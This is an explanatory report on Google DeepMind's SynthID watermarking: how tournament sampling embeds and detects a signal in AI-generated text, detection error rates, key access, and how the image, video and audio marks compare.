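# Google's SynthID Text Watermark: What Can Be Detected, by Whom, and Whether It Works as a Watermark

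## What is a text watermark, and what is it meant to do?

SynthID is a system developed by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for hiding a machine-readable signal in images, video, audio and text that AI models produce. Google staff say that text from the company's hosted Gemini models contains the signal, but SynthID Detector, the checking site that Google opened to the public in October 2026, does not accept text. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site accepts 20 file formats, all of them for images, video or audio.

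The developer of a small European game ran into this gap in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*. EU law required the developer to mark the game's AI-written text in machine-readable form, unless the model's supplier already did. Google staff first said that text from the Gemini API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) had no watermark, then corrected themselves and said it did. Staff later added that no public or self-service tool exists for checking such text.

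A watermark is a signal in the content itself that a matching detector can find. It lets people find out later where the content came from (its provenance), in this case an AI system. An image has millions of pixels that can be adjusted by amounts too small to see, but plain text has only its words, and readers notice a wrong one. The signal therefore has to go into choices between words that would work equally well.

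### Why there is room for a signal

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This draw is called sampling, and it is why a chatbot usually words its answer differently when asked the same question twice.

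Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which explains the mark this AI company puts in text from its Claude models, gives an example of how a model chooses words. After "The weather today was cold and", a model will hardly ever write "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" both fit well. Suppose the model gives those two words a 40% probability each. A random number ordinarily determines which one appears, and the choice hardly matters to the reader.

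A watermark changes where that randomness comes from. The software uses a secret number, called the key, and the last few tokens of the text to compute a score for each candidate token. The scores look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same preceding tokens always give the same scores. If "overcast" scores 1 here and "grey" scores 0, the software favours "overcast". After different preceding words, it may favour "grey" instead. Google DeepMind described its method, SynthID-Text, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). The paper shows that a scheme of this kind can leave every token with exactly the probability the model gave it, on average over the random scores. SynthID-Text does this with a knockout contest between candidate tokens.

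Anthropic, whose watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves still look random and no player gains an advantage, but someone who kept a list of the moves and knew where in pi the players had started could later work out that the game had used pi.

The method needs a choice between plausible next tokens. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" will do, and a scoring rule that picked another word would make the text false. Entropy is the technical term for how much freedom the model has at a given step. It is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain. Google DeepMind's first announcement of the text mark, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), lists essays, theatre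 scripts and variations on an email as good material, and the capital of France or a recited Wordsworth poem as bad. Computer code also tends to be poor material, since much of it has to be exact.

Text can also be watermarked after it is written, by swapping synonyms by rule or inserting special characters, but Dathathri and colleagues point out that such edits can leave noticeable traces. Another way is to train a model to respond to particular trigger phrases. This helps a company prove that someone has misused its model, but it leaves ordinary output unmarked.

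### Embedder, key, signal, detector

A watermark of this kind has four parts. The embedder is the software that biases the choice of tokens while the model is writing. The key determines which tokens the embedder favors at each step. The signal is the resulting surplus of high-scoring tokens, spread thinly over the whole text. The detector takes a text and the key, recomputes the scores, and checks whether the surplus is larger than chance would produce. It does not need the language model, so checking takes little compute.

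A text detector recognises only watermarks made with the key it holds. Anthropic uses a version of Google's published method with its own key, so a detector built for Gemini text would find no watermark in text from Claude. For images, video and audio, SynthID Detector covers several companies, because OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao have adopted SynthID alongside Google, but it finds nothing in media from companies that have not. Rijo quotes the site's warning that it "is not a general AI detector."

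A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged as watermarked. The results are measured by the true positive rate, which is the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of unwatermarked texts that it flags wrongly. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the detector wrongly flags fewer texts but misses more watermarked ones.

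In a simplified scheme with invented numbers, the key assigns a 1 to half of all tokens and a 0 to the other half, with a new assignment at each step. The embedder favors tokens that score 1, so that they make up 60% of marked text. An unmarked passage of 200 tokens will contain about 100 ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, and a marked one will contain about 120. If the detector flags every passage with at least 117 ones, it wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked passages and catches about 70% of marked ones. Lowering the threshold to 110 raises the detection rate to about 93%, but also raises the false positive rate to about 9%. Longer text helps far more than adjusting the threshold. At 800 tokens, the same scheme catches practically every marked passage while still wrongly flagging only 1% of unmarked ones.

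OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own text watermark in October 2026, and its detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a false positive target of 1%, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. At those rates, the chance that a flag is correct depends on how common marked text is. If 100 of 1,000 passages were marked, the detector would flag 80 correctly and 9 wrongly, so about one flag in ten would be wrong. If only 10 were marked, it would flag 8 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so a flag would more likely be wrong than right. Even a low false positive rate can therefore be far too high for someone who screens large amounts of mostly human writing.

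Even a correct flag does not show how much a model contributed to a text. Anthropic says that its mark shows Claude was likely involved at some point, but cannot be used to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A translation by Claude has the full mark because Claude chose every word, although the ideas may be entirely someone else's. The absence of a mark shows even less, since the text may come from a person, from another company's model, or from the watermarked model in a passage too short to test.

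### Metadata, labels and classifiers

People often speak of watermarks together with three other ways of telling where content came from, which work differently and fail differently.

Metadata is information attached to a file, separate from what the file shows. The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Under its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, software bundles statements about a file's origin and signs the bundle cryptographically, so that a checker can verify who vouches for the statements. Metadata can tell a reader much more than a watermark can, including how someone edited the file, but it is also easy to lose. Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) warn in *Google’s SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* that uploading a picture to social media or converting it to another format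 can strip the metadata out.

Plain text normally has no file to attach anything to. The game developer on Google's forum inspected a live response from the Gemini API and found no provenance metadata in it. Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a software library, describes a workaround in the C2PA specification, in which a program writes the signed bundle into the text as a run of invisible Unicode characters that survive copying and pasting. The specification reserves this for cases where no other method is feasible. A January 2026 document on the website of the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding the world's scripts, objects that the scheme uses valid characters in a way the standard does not allow.

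A visible label is a notice, such as a line under a chatbot's answer saying that AI wrote it. Readers can see it without a detector or a key, and anybody can delete it. A company may use a watermark without a label. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out to its clients that Claude's text has an invisible statistical mark and no visible notice.

A classifier is a program that estimates from a text's style whether AI wrote it. Commercial AI detectors such as Pangram are classifiers, and the features they look for include phrases that models overuse. Anthropic gives the word "quietly" as an example of overuse. A classifier needs no cooperation from the company whose model wrote the text, so in principle it can cover every model, but it can judge a text only by its resemblance to other writing. Dathathri and colleagues note that classifiers do badly on kinds of text unlike their training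 data and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than other writers. They also expect the differences that classifiers rely on to shrink as models improve. They are Google researchers arguing for Google's method, but Thomson and colleagues, who are academics in Australia, report the same bias against non-native English speakers.

An AI company could also keep a copy of everything its models write and search the copies for a match. This would require storing every user's conversations, and Dathathri and colleagues set the approach aside partly for privacy reasons.

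Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft a complaint to a landlord and copies one paragraph of the answer into an email. The notice under the chatbot's answer stays in the chat window unless the sender selects it too. Content Credentials don't carry over because the sender copied words, not a file. If the chatbot had written invisible characters into the paragraph, they might carry over, but software can remove them without changing the visible words, and the library mentioned above includes a function for this. The watermark carries over intact because it consists of the choice of words, and it would remain even if the sender retyped the paragraph by hand. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page for users, makes the same point about copying and pasting.

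Even if the mark arrives intact, the detector may miss it. A 100-token paragraph contains little evidence, and in the toy scheme above the detector would catch only about four in ten such paragraphs at a 1% false positive rate. Rewording the complaint weakens the signal further. Rijo reports that detection of OpenAI's mark falls to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. The landlord can also run a classifier, which doesn't need a watermark, but it only gives a guess based on the email's style.

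### Who might want to know

Ordinary readers, like the landlord, may wonder whether the person who sent a message or posted a review wrote it themselves. Teachers have a similar question about essays, but a false positive can lead them to accuse a student who did nothing wrong. Journalists and fact-checkers want to know where a leaked statement or supposed eyewitness account came from before they repeat it, and they can usually weigh a detector's result alongside other evidence. Online platforms would be checking millions of posts, so even a very low false positive rate would produce many mistakes.

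Regulators enforcing the EU's AI Act need to test whether a company's output really has a mark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* explains that the Act requires providers of generative AI to make generated text identifiable by machine. It also calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. Regulators can test samples they generate themselves, as long as they have a detector. Companies that build products on another company's model, like the game developer on the forum, need much the same assurance about the text they pass on to customers.

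The AI company may also use detection to check whether its model wrote a text that someone complains about, or to keep its models' old output out of the training data for new ones. It is the only party on this list certain to have the key, and it decides who else may use a detector. Anthropic, for instance, offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, as well as to some businesses that must verify marks on their own Claude output. The preview does not include members of the public who want to check, for example, a suspicious email.

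## How does SynthID put a signal into text and read it back?

SynthID-Text changes only how the software draws the next token, after it has applied its usual settings for trimming or sharpening the model's probabilities. The method has three parts. A seed generator produces a new random-looking number at each position in the text, a sampling rule uses that number to choose the token, and a scoring function later measures how closely a text follows the numbers. Dathathri and colleagues took the seed generator from earlier watermarking research and developed the sampling rule, called tournament sampling, themselves.

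### From the key to the g-values

At each position, the software uses a hash function to scramble the watermarking key and the previous four tokens into a single number, the seed. The seed depends on nothing else, so anyone with the key and the finished text can recompute it.

With a window of four tokens, changing one word disturbs up to five positions, its own and the next four, whose seeds depended on it. A longer window therefore makes the mark easier to damage by editing. It also makes the mark easier to detect in unedited text, according to *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), a post by Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, announcing the method's release in its software library. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines two marks in one text, one with a short window that survives light editing and one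 with a very long window that breaks, so that a detector can identify watermarked text that someone has altered.

The seed determines the g-values, which are the tokens' scores in each round of the tournament. In the paper's main configuration, a g-value is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the software computes it by hashing the token, the round number and the seed. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, so at each position every token in the vocabulary has its own row of 30 zeros and ones. At the next position all the rows are different. No word is favoured throughout the text, so a plain count of words would not reveal the watermark.

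### The tournament

In its simplest form, the tournament has one round and two candidates. The software draws two tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so implausible tokens rarely enter. It may draw the same token twice. It then keeps the token with the higher g-value, or picks one of the two at random if the g-values are equal.

The full version is a knockout tournament. With three rounds, the software draws eight candidates and pairs them off. The first g-value decides the four opening matches, the second decides the two semi-finals, and the third decides the final, whose winner goes into the text.

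*How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example that also applies to Gemini, because Anthropic's watermark is a version of Google's. After "The weather today is cold and", a hypothetical model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%. For the three rounds, "grey" has g-values of 1-0-1, "overcast" 0-1-0, "gloomy" 0-0-1 and "cloudy" 1-0-0. The eight draws produce "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and the other two words once each. In the first round, one "grey" beats an "overcast" because its g-value is higher, and "cloudy", "overcast" and a second "grey" win the other three matches on coin flips. In the semi-finals, one "grey" beats "cloudy" on a coin flip, while "overcast", the only word with a 1 in this round, beats the other "grey". The remaining "grey" wins the final with a 1 against a 0 for "overcast".

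Thirty rounds played out like this would need 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, for every token. The software can avoid the draws by calculating the winner's probabilities directly. Feng and colleagues give the formula for one round with two candidates in each match:

new probability = old probability × (1 + g − q)

Here g is the token's g-value in that round, and q is the combined probability of all tokens whose g-value is 1. Tokens with a 1 gain, tokens with a 0 lose, and the new probabilities go into the next round as the old ones. For Raschka's four words, the formula gives these values:

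| Word | g-values | Model's probability | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 1, 0, 1 | 50% | 72.5% | 62.7% | 82.4% |
| overcast | 0, 1, 0 | 30% | 13.5% | 25.2% | 7.9% |
| gloomy | 0, 0, 1 | 15% | 6.8% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| cloudy | 1, 0, 0 | 5% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

A single draw from the last column gives every word the same chance of appearing as the eight-candidate tournament does.

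Watermarking slows text generation only slightly. Dathathri and colleagues timed Gemma 7B-IT, one of Google's small open models, at 15.527 milliseconds per token without the watermark and 15.615 with 30 rounds of watermarking, a slowdown of 0.57%. Adding the watermark is more complicated in large services because they often use speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The paper describes two ways to combine this with a watermark. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the service down, and the other keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark.

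### Does the watermark change what the model writes?

This particular seed raises "grey" from 50% to 82%, but another might raise "gloomy" just as much. Over all possible seeds, g and q both average one half, so the factor 1 + g − q averages exactly 1 and each word keeps the probability that the model gave it. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortion and prove that it holds for any number of rounds, provided that each match has exactly two candidates.

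The proof covers one token with a fresh seed. In a long answer, the same four tokens can easily occur twice, which produces the same seed and biases the next token in the same direction as before. Earlier research had shown that such repeated bias can damage the text, for instance by sending the model into loops. SynthID-Text therefore keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used and, when one recurs, draws the next token without a watermark. This step, called repeated context masking, extends the guarantee from single tokens to a whole response, so any given answer is as likely, averaged over keys, as it would be without the watermark.

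The reach of the guarantee depends on how long the software keeps the list. It can clear the list after each response, keep it for the last several responses, or never clear it. Keeping it longer protects the text better but leaves more tokens unmarked and takes more computing. Dathathri and colleagues mostly clear it after each response, and they acknowledge that this makes answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied than they would be without the watermark. If a thousand people send the same prompt, their answers all start from the same context and therefore the same g-values, so they lean towards the same opening words. The answers still differ because candidates are drawn at random.

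The method also has a distortionary variant, with three or more candidates in each match. Extra candidates strengthen the signal by making it more likely that at least one has a g-value of 1, but the average probabilities no longer match the model's. If there are only two possible words, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, one round with two candidates leaves those figures unchanged on average and gives the chosen word an expected g-value of 0.545. One round with three candidates raises the expected g-value to about 0.568, but the rarer word now appears 11.8% of the time, and further rounds would increase this distortion. Google chose the non-distortionary variant for Gemini.

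### The live test on Gemini users

Non-distortion is a theorem about averages, and Google also tested whether users would notice a difference. Before turning the watermark on for everyone, it sent a random fraction of Gemini chatbot queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Users could rate any answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as usual, and Dathathri and colleagues compared the ratings across about 20 million responses.

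The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower than the unwatermarked model's, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT side by side, on 3,000 questions that called for an explanation. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Automated benchmarks showed no difference either.

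This is good evidence that the watermark does not spoil answers. The assignment was random, the sample was very large, and the raters were using the product for their own purposes. However, Google was testing its own system and published only the ratings from the small study. A thumbs-up is also a crude measure, and most users never give one. The test also could not have detected the loss of variety between answers, because someone who sees one answer cannot tell that many other people got a similar one.

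The experiment measured only quality. Nobody asked users to find the watermark, and they had no tool for detecting it. The 20 million responses show that Google can watermark text at scale without annoying people, but not how well the watermark can be read.

### How much signal one token carries

Readability depends on how much choice the model had, and for a tournament with one round and two candidates the relationship is simple enough to work out. If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner has a g-value of 0 only when both have a 0. That happens one time in four, so the winner's g-value averages 3/4. If both candidates are the same token, the contest decides nothing, and the g-value is a coin flip that averages 1/2. The probability of drawing the same token twice is Σp², which means squaring each token's probability and adding up the results. The expected g-value of the chosen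 token is therefore:

1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

*More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of watermarks that work in several rounds, uses the same formula, written as 3/4 − Σp²/4.

Suppose the model has three options, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then Σp² is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the expected g-value is 0.655. In 200 such tokens, a detector would count about 131 ones, compared with about 100 in unmarked text. That is about 4.4 standard deviations above chance, and fewer than one in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

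If the model is instead almost certain, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Σp² rises to 0.98, the expected g-value falls to 0.505, and 200 tokens contain about 101 ones. That is about 0.1 standard deviations above chance, too small a difference for any detector to recognize. Matching the evidence in the first case would take nearly 200,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels. The watermark still operates at every position, but it has little effect because nearly every match is between two copies of the same token.

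Real text mixes both kinds of position, in proportions that depend on the subject, the model and the model's settings. One important setting is temperature, which flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues also point out that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. Text from a better model may therefore be harder to watermark.

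### Why later rounds add less

Each round gives every token a value of zero or one, so thirty rounds give the detector thirty values per token to average. This provides less than thirty times the evidence of one round, because each round narrows the choice of tokens left for the next.

In the example with four weather words, Σp² is 0.365 before the tournament, so the expected g-value in the first round is 0.659. After three rounds "grey" dominates and Σp² has risen to 0.69, so the expected g-value in a fourth round would be only 0.577. The decline isn't always steady in a single case, and here round 2 happened to favour "overcast", which was behind, making the probabilities slightly more even. But Chen and colleagues prove that, averaged over keys, neither the entropy nor the expected share of ones can rise from one round to the next. This is because mixing several lopsided sets of probabilities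 gives a flatter one. A round produces sets that mix back into exactly the probabilities it started from, so those sets must on average be more lopsided than the starting point.

In their experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, entropy fell with every round. They also varied the number of rounds and measured how many watermarked passages of 250 tokens a detector caught when set to wrongly flag one unmarked passage in 10,000. Going from 25 rounds to 30 lowered the detection rate from 88.6% to 88.4% with Llama, and from 85.5% to 83.2% with Mistral 7B, another open model. Extra rounds can evidently make detection slightly worse, at least with the simple detector they used. It weights every round equally, so late rounds that carry almost no signal dilute the stronger signal from early ones.

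Their remedy is to weaken each round by mixing the tournament's probabilities with those from before the round, in a ratio of 80 to 20. This leaves more entropy for later rounds and still preserves the model's distribution on average. At 30 rounds, it raised detection to 90.5% with Llama and 87.4% with Mistral. The gain is modest, and the tests covered only models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, but the results suggest that SynthID-Text's published settings are not the best possible.

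### Reading the mark back

The detector first splits the text into tokens, using the same tokenizer as the model that wrote it. For each token, it combines the four preceding tokens with the key to get the seed, then computes the token's 30 g-values. It skips the first four tokens, which don't have a full window before them, and any position where a context repeats, because the embedder did not mark those.

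The detector can work without knowing which candidates lost, because it uses only the g-values of the tokens in the text. In unmarked text, these behave like fair coin tosses. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) models a 31-round version this way, treating each token's total as the number of heads in 31 tosses. With 30 rounds and 200 usable tokens, the detector has 6,000 g-values to average. In unmarked text that average will be close to 0.5, and if the g-values are independent, it will exceed 0.515 only about 1% of the time. Watermarked text should have a higher average, provided the model had enough plausible tokens to choose from.

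Dathathri and colleagues describe several ways to decide from the g-values whether a text is watermarked. One is the mean score, the unweighted average of the g-values over all tokens and rounds. It requires no training, and its false positive rate can be calculated from the coin-flip model.

The weighted mean gives early rounds more influence than late ones. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that later rounds choose among candidates with less entropy and so provide less evidence. It is less clear how much the weighting helps in practice. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) left the weighted mean out of its comparison, partly because the results were so close to those of the plain mean, especially at high temperatures. This fits the theory, because more entropy remains in the late rounds at high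 temperatures, so there is less need to weight them differently.

The Bayesian detector estimates the probability that a text has the watermark, given all its g-values. *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026) lays out the calculation. It starts with the prior odds that the text is watermarked and multiplies them by a factor for each token in each round. The size of the factor depends on how likely it is that the match was between two different tokens. If it certainly was, a g-value of 1 is one and a half times as likely in watermarked text as in unmarked text, and a 0 is half as likely. If the chance was only 2%, the factors are 1.01 and 0.99, so the g-value barely changes the odds. The text doesn't show which tokens were in each match, so the detector has to learn from examples how often they differ.

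Dathathri and colleagues used the Bayesian detector for their main results and report that it performs better than the simpler scores, but it needs more preparation. Hugging Face recommends training it on at least 10,000 examples, some watermarked and some not, and each new key requires training a new detector. Its output also depends on its training data. For this reason, *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, tests SynthID-Text with a score that has a calculable false positive rate instead. The Bayesian detector may be more accurate on text like its training data, but the mean score makes it easier to state how often a flag will be wrong, which may matter more when accusing a student.

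A detector can also return a result other than yes or no. Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit* quotes Google's developer documentation, which lists three possible results for the Bayesian detector. The Nature paper describes a version that abstains when the score is inconclusive.

Computing any of these scores requires the key, but not the language model, the prompt or the model's probabilities. With a wrong key, every seed comes out differently, so the g-values are unrelated to those used to generate the text, and a watermarked text averages about 0.5, as a person's writing would. There is no error message, so the text just appears to have no watermark.

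### What Google released, and what it kept

Google made the method open source on 23 October 2024, the day the Nature paper appeared. *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* (Mullins, 2024) presented it to developers as a way to watermark and detect text "generated by your GenAI product". The release was a kit for people who run their own models.

The version of SynthID Text for practical use is part of Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running open models. A developer supplies a list of keys, preferably 20 to 30 random numbers, and the length of the window, and the library watermarks whatever the model writes. Without these settings, the text is unmarked. Models that share a tokenizer can also share keys and a detector, so a company with several related models could check for text from all of them at once.

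The other version is Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text*, a reference implementation for researchers who want to reproduce the paper's results. It works with Gemma and with GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and includes the mean, weighted mean and Bayesian scores. The key is a list of numbers, one for each round of the tournament. According to the documentation, the code should not be used in a product, and its hash function is not guaranteed to be cryptographically secure.

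With this code, anyone can inspect the method, mark text from an open model and test how well the mark holds up. Outsiders have done so, including Chen and colleagues, who experimented on Llama and Mistral. Their findings are evidence about the method but only indirect evidence about Gemini, because Gemini has different probabilities, settings and keys, and nobody outside Google can test it in the same way.

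Google did not release the keys for Gemini. Its documentation tells developers to keep their own keys private because anyone who has them could copy the watermark onto other text, a risk that matters in deciding who should have a detector. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, Google staff confirmed that the open-source detector works only for self-hosted models whose keys the user manages. If the game developer in that thread had run it on Gemini's output with the sample keys from the documentation, the score would have been near 0.5 whether or not Google had watermarked the text.

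## How do SynthID's marks in images, video and audio differ from its mark in text?

SynthID-Text hides its signal in choices the model already makes as it generates text. For images, video and audio, Google instead changes the content itself, too slightly to notice, and uses neural networks to design the signal.

### Two networks trained as a pair

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image system, which Google had by then used on more than ten billion images and video frames. An encoder network makes a copy of a finished image with slightly altered pixels. A decoder network can then score any image for the presence of the mark, without the original image or the prompt.

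Google trained the two networks together. The encoder marks an image, the training software alters the result at random, for instance by cropping or compressing it, and the decoder has to tell it apart from an unmarked image with similar alterations. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the networks that minimise the average of

loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

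Here x is an image, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a random alteration. The condition requires the visible difference d between the original and the marked copy to stay below a small limit ε. Unlike the text mark, whose pattern the g-values specify in advance, the image mark has no preset pattern. Google also added training terms that penalise a mark if it would still work when copied onto another picture.

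The decoder can also read a payload, a short hidden message that can identify which model or customer an image came from. SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partner companies, carries 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. Detection and payload are separate outputs, so the decoder can still detect the watermark when the payload is too damaged to read.

Some image watermarks steer the generation process, as SynthID-Text does. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites Tree-Ring as an example and reports that it is more than 90% accurate even after 90% of the pixels are cropped out, but such methods need access to the model and suit only one type of image generator. Google preferred to mark finished images because one encoder can then serve all its present and future models. However, this mark always alters the picture, whereas SynthID-Text can preserve the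 model's probabilities on average.

Google therefore had to test whether people could see the mark. During development, team members compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, with the goal that they would do little better than guessing at which was marked. For the published study, outside raters looked for flaws in 1,000 images from Google's Imagen model. Each watermarking method received 5,000 ratings of marked versions and 5,000 of unmarked ones. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws of the methods compared.

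Images have no equivalent of the coin-flip model used to set the threshold for text, so Gowal and colleagues compare each image's score with those of a reserved set of marked and unmarked images. The system can abstain when the result is unclear.

### What the image tests measured

The published accuracy figures are for SynthID-O, not the public SynthID Detector. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the portal's documents.

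Gowal and colleagues used SynthID-O to mark 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and altered them in 30 ways that are easy on a phone or computer, such as rotation, colour filters, added text and JPEG compression. They used a single threshold, at which the detector wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked images after the same alterations at full strength. The detector caught 99.98% of marked images when the alterations were of random strength. With each alteration at full strength, it caught 99.72%, compared with 83.37% for the best competing method. Combinations of alterations were the hardest test, and at full strength SynthID-O caught 98.06%, compared with 55.96% for the best competitor.

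The payload was more fragile. Under the most severe combinations, the decoder read 89.46% of the bits correctly, leaving about 14 of 136 wrong before any error correction.

These are very good results for everyday handling. However, "worst case" means the most severe alterations in a range the researchers chose, within which raters still found the picture usable, not the worst an attacker could do. The test also used ordinary photographs, while the paper lists logos, pixel art and nearly uniform pictures as difficult to mark. Google was also testing its own system, which it had trained on a wide range of alterations it chose. That probably helped it against competitors trained to withstand other sets of alterations.

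Gowal and colleagues discuss attacks at length but give no detection rates for them. An attacker may try to remove the mark from an AI image or forge it on a real one. Either is easier for someone who has the networks themselves, or the same picture with and without the mark, than for someone who can only submit files to a detector. Marks added after generation are particularly vulnerable to attackers with such pairs, which make the pattern easier to isolate. Attackers can also calculate tiny changes that mislead the decoder, practise on a substitute network, or have another AI model redraw the picture. Google says it made the mark robust against weak redrawing models. It regards perfect security as impossible and aims to make attacks without inside access too expensive to carry out at scale.

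An outside project has tried to weaken the image mark. PPC Land, the trade site that Rijo writes for, reports that Alosh Denny analysed about 123,000 Gemini images in 2026 and found a pattern at fixed frequencies. Denny then reduced the pattern's phase coherence, a measure of how regular it is, by 91% without visibly damaging the images. If this is right, the mark depends less on each image's content than Google's account suggests, and forging it would be easier. But these are Denny's own measurements, and they do not show whether Google's detector would find the mark less often.

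### Video and audio

Google has published an outline of its method for video and audio but no accuracy figures. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it developed its video mark from the image tool and embeds it in the pixels of every frame. Gowal and colleagues expect their conclusions about threats and deployment to apply to other media, but they tested only still images.

Their results do not establish how well the video mark works. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that a video mark also has to withstand recompression, clipping, changes in timing and each platform's own processing. But a video gives the detector many marked frames to examine, though Google has not published how its detector combines them. Android Authority reports that the Gemini app checks picture and sound separately and can find a mark in, for example, ten seconds of the sound but none in the picture.

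Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, an older overview page, describes how the software marks audio. The software turns the sound wave into a spectrogram, an image of how the frequencies change over time, adds the mark to this image, and converts the image back into sound. Google DeepMind says the mark withstands added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed, but does not say how often.

Other audio watermarks have failed under some kinds of processing, so test figures for SynthID's audio mark would be useful. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) names four established methods that survive most ordinary distortions but not a neural codec, a network that compresses sound by discarding details listeners will not miss, such as an inaudible watermark. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, report similar failures with noise-removal software and show that training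 against such processing helps. Neither result is about SynthID, and Google has published no comparable test of its audio mark.

### Five differences from text

| | Images, video and audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Room for a signal | Hundreds of thousands of values even in a small image | One choice of token at a time, sometimes with no real alternative |
| Marking after generation | Possible without noticeable change | Requires rewording |
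| Copying and editing | Copies often lose quality, and Google trains the image mark for this | Copies are exact, but rewriting and translation weaken the mark |
| Short items | One detailed image can be enough; no published minimum for video or audio | Needs at least a few sentences |
| Metadata as a second layer | Available, but easily lost | Normally unavailable for free-form text |

An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. If software can raise or lower each value by one step or leave it unchanged, the changes could in theory carry about 1.2 million bits. A 200-token text in which the model always has two equally likely options can carry at most 200 bits. Real marks carry far less than either limit, because compression would erase most one-step changes and a detector needs repetition to recover from damage. SynthID-O has about 5,800 colour values for each bit of its payload,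 and this surplus lets the mark survive damage to the image. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) explains that a larger payload still tends to make a mark more visible or more fragile.

Adding a mark to finished text means changing its words. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, researchers at Meta had language models reword existing text while watermarking it. In one example, from *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge tells the Ghost that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about him, and the watermarked version loses the pun by changing this to "more of gristle than of flesh". The mark is strong, since unmarked text would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring as high.

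Code was even harder to mark by rewording. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reworded functions, at least 90% still worked, but the detector caught practically none of them at a 0.1% false positive rate. When a smaller model did so with its randomness turned up, 71% still worked, and the detector caught 29% of those. These figures are for the best of the marks compared, which included SynthID-Text. A company like the game developer's could therefore mark an existing picture by running it through an image encoder, but could mark finished dialogue only by having a model rewrite it.

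Taking a screenshot of an image or uploading it usually changes its pixels, but copying text keeps every token. Google DeepMind says that its text mark survives cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

Google DeepMind's older page says text marking works for "as few as three sentences" but gives no detection rate. A single image can be enough, but not always. Google's help page for the Gemini app, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, lists two common reasons for an unclear result: the content had too little detail to mark, or the AI edit was too small.

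The same app also reads Content Credentials in image, video and audio files. A screenshot removes the credentials but usually leaves the watermark, while heavy editing may damage the watermark but leave the credentials intact. Copied text normally has no second layer of marking. According to PPC Land, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content calls for two layers in images, video and audio, and for a watermark in free-form text only above 200 tokens.

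### Is text harder in principle?

Text cannot carry a watermark when there is no freedom in its wording, and images have a milder form of the same problem. Gowal and colleagues compare nearly uniform pictures to text with zero entropy and suggest leaving such pictures unmarked. The problem arises more often in text because people frequently ask chatbots for short facts and exact code, but rarely ask an image model for a nearly uniform picture.

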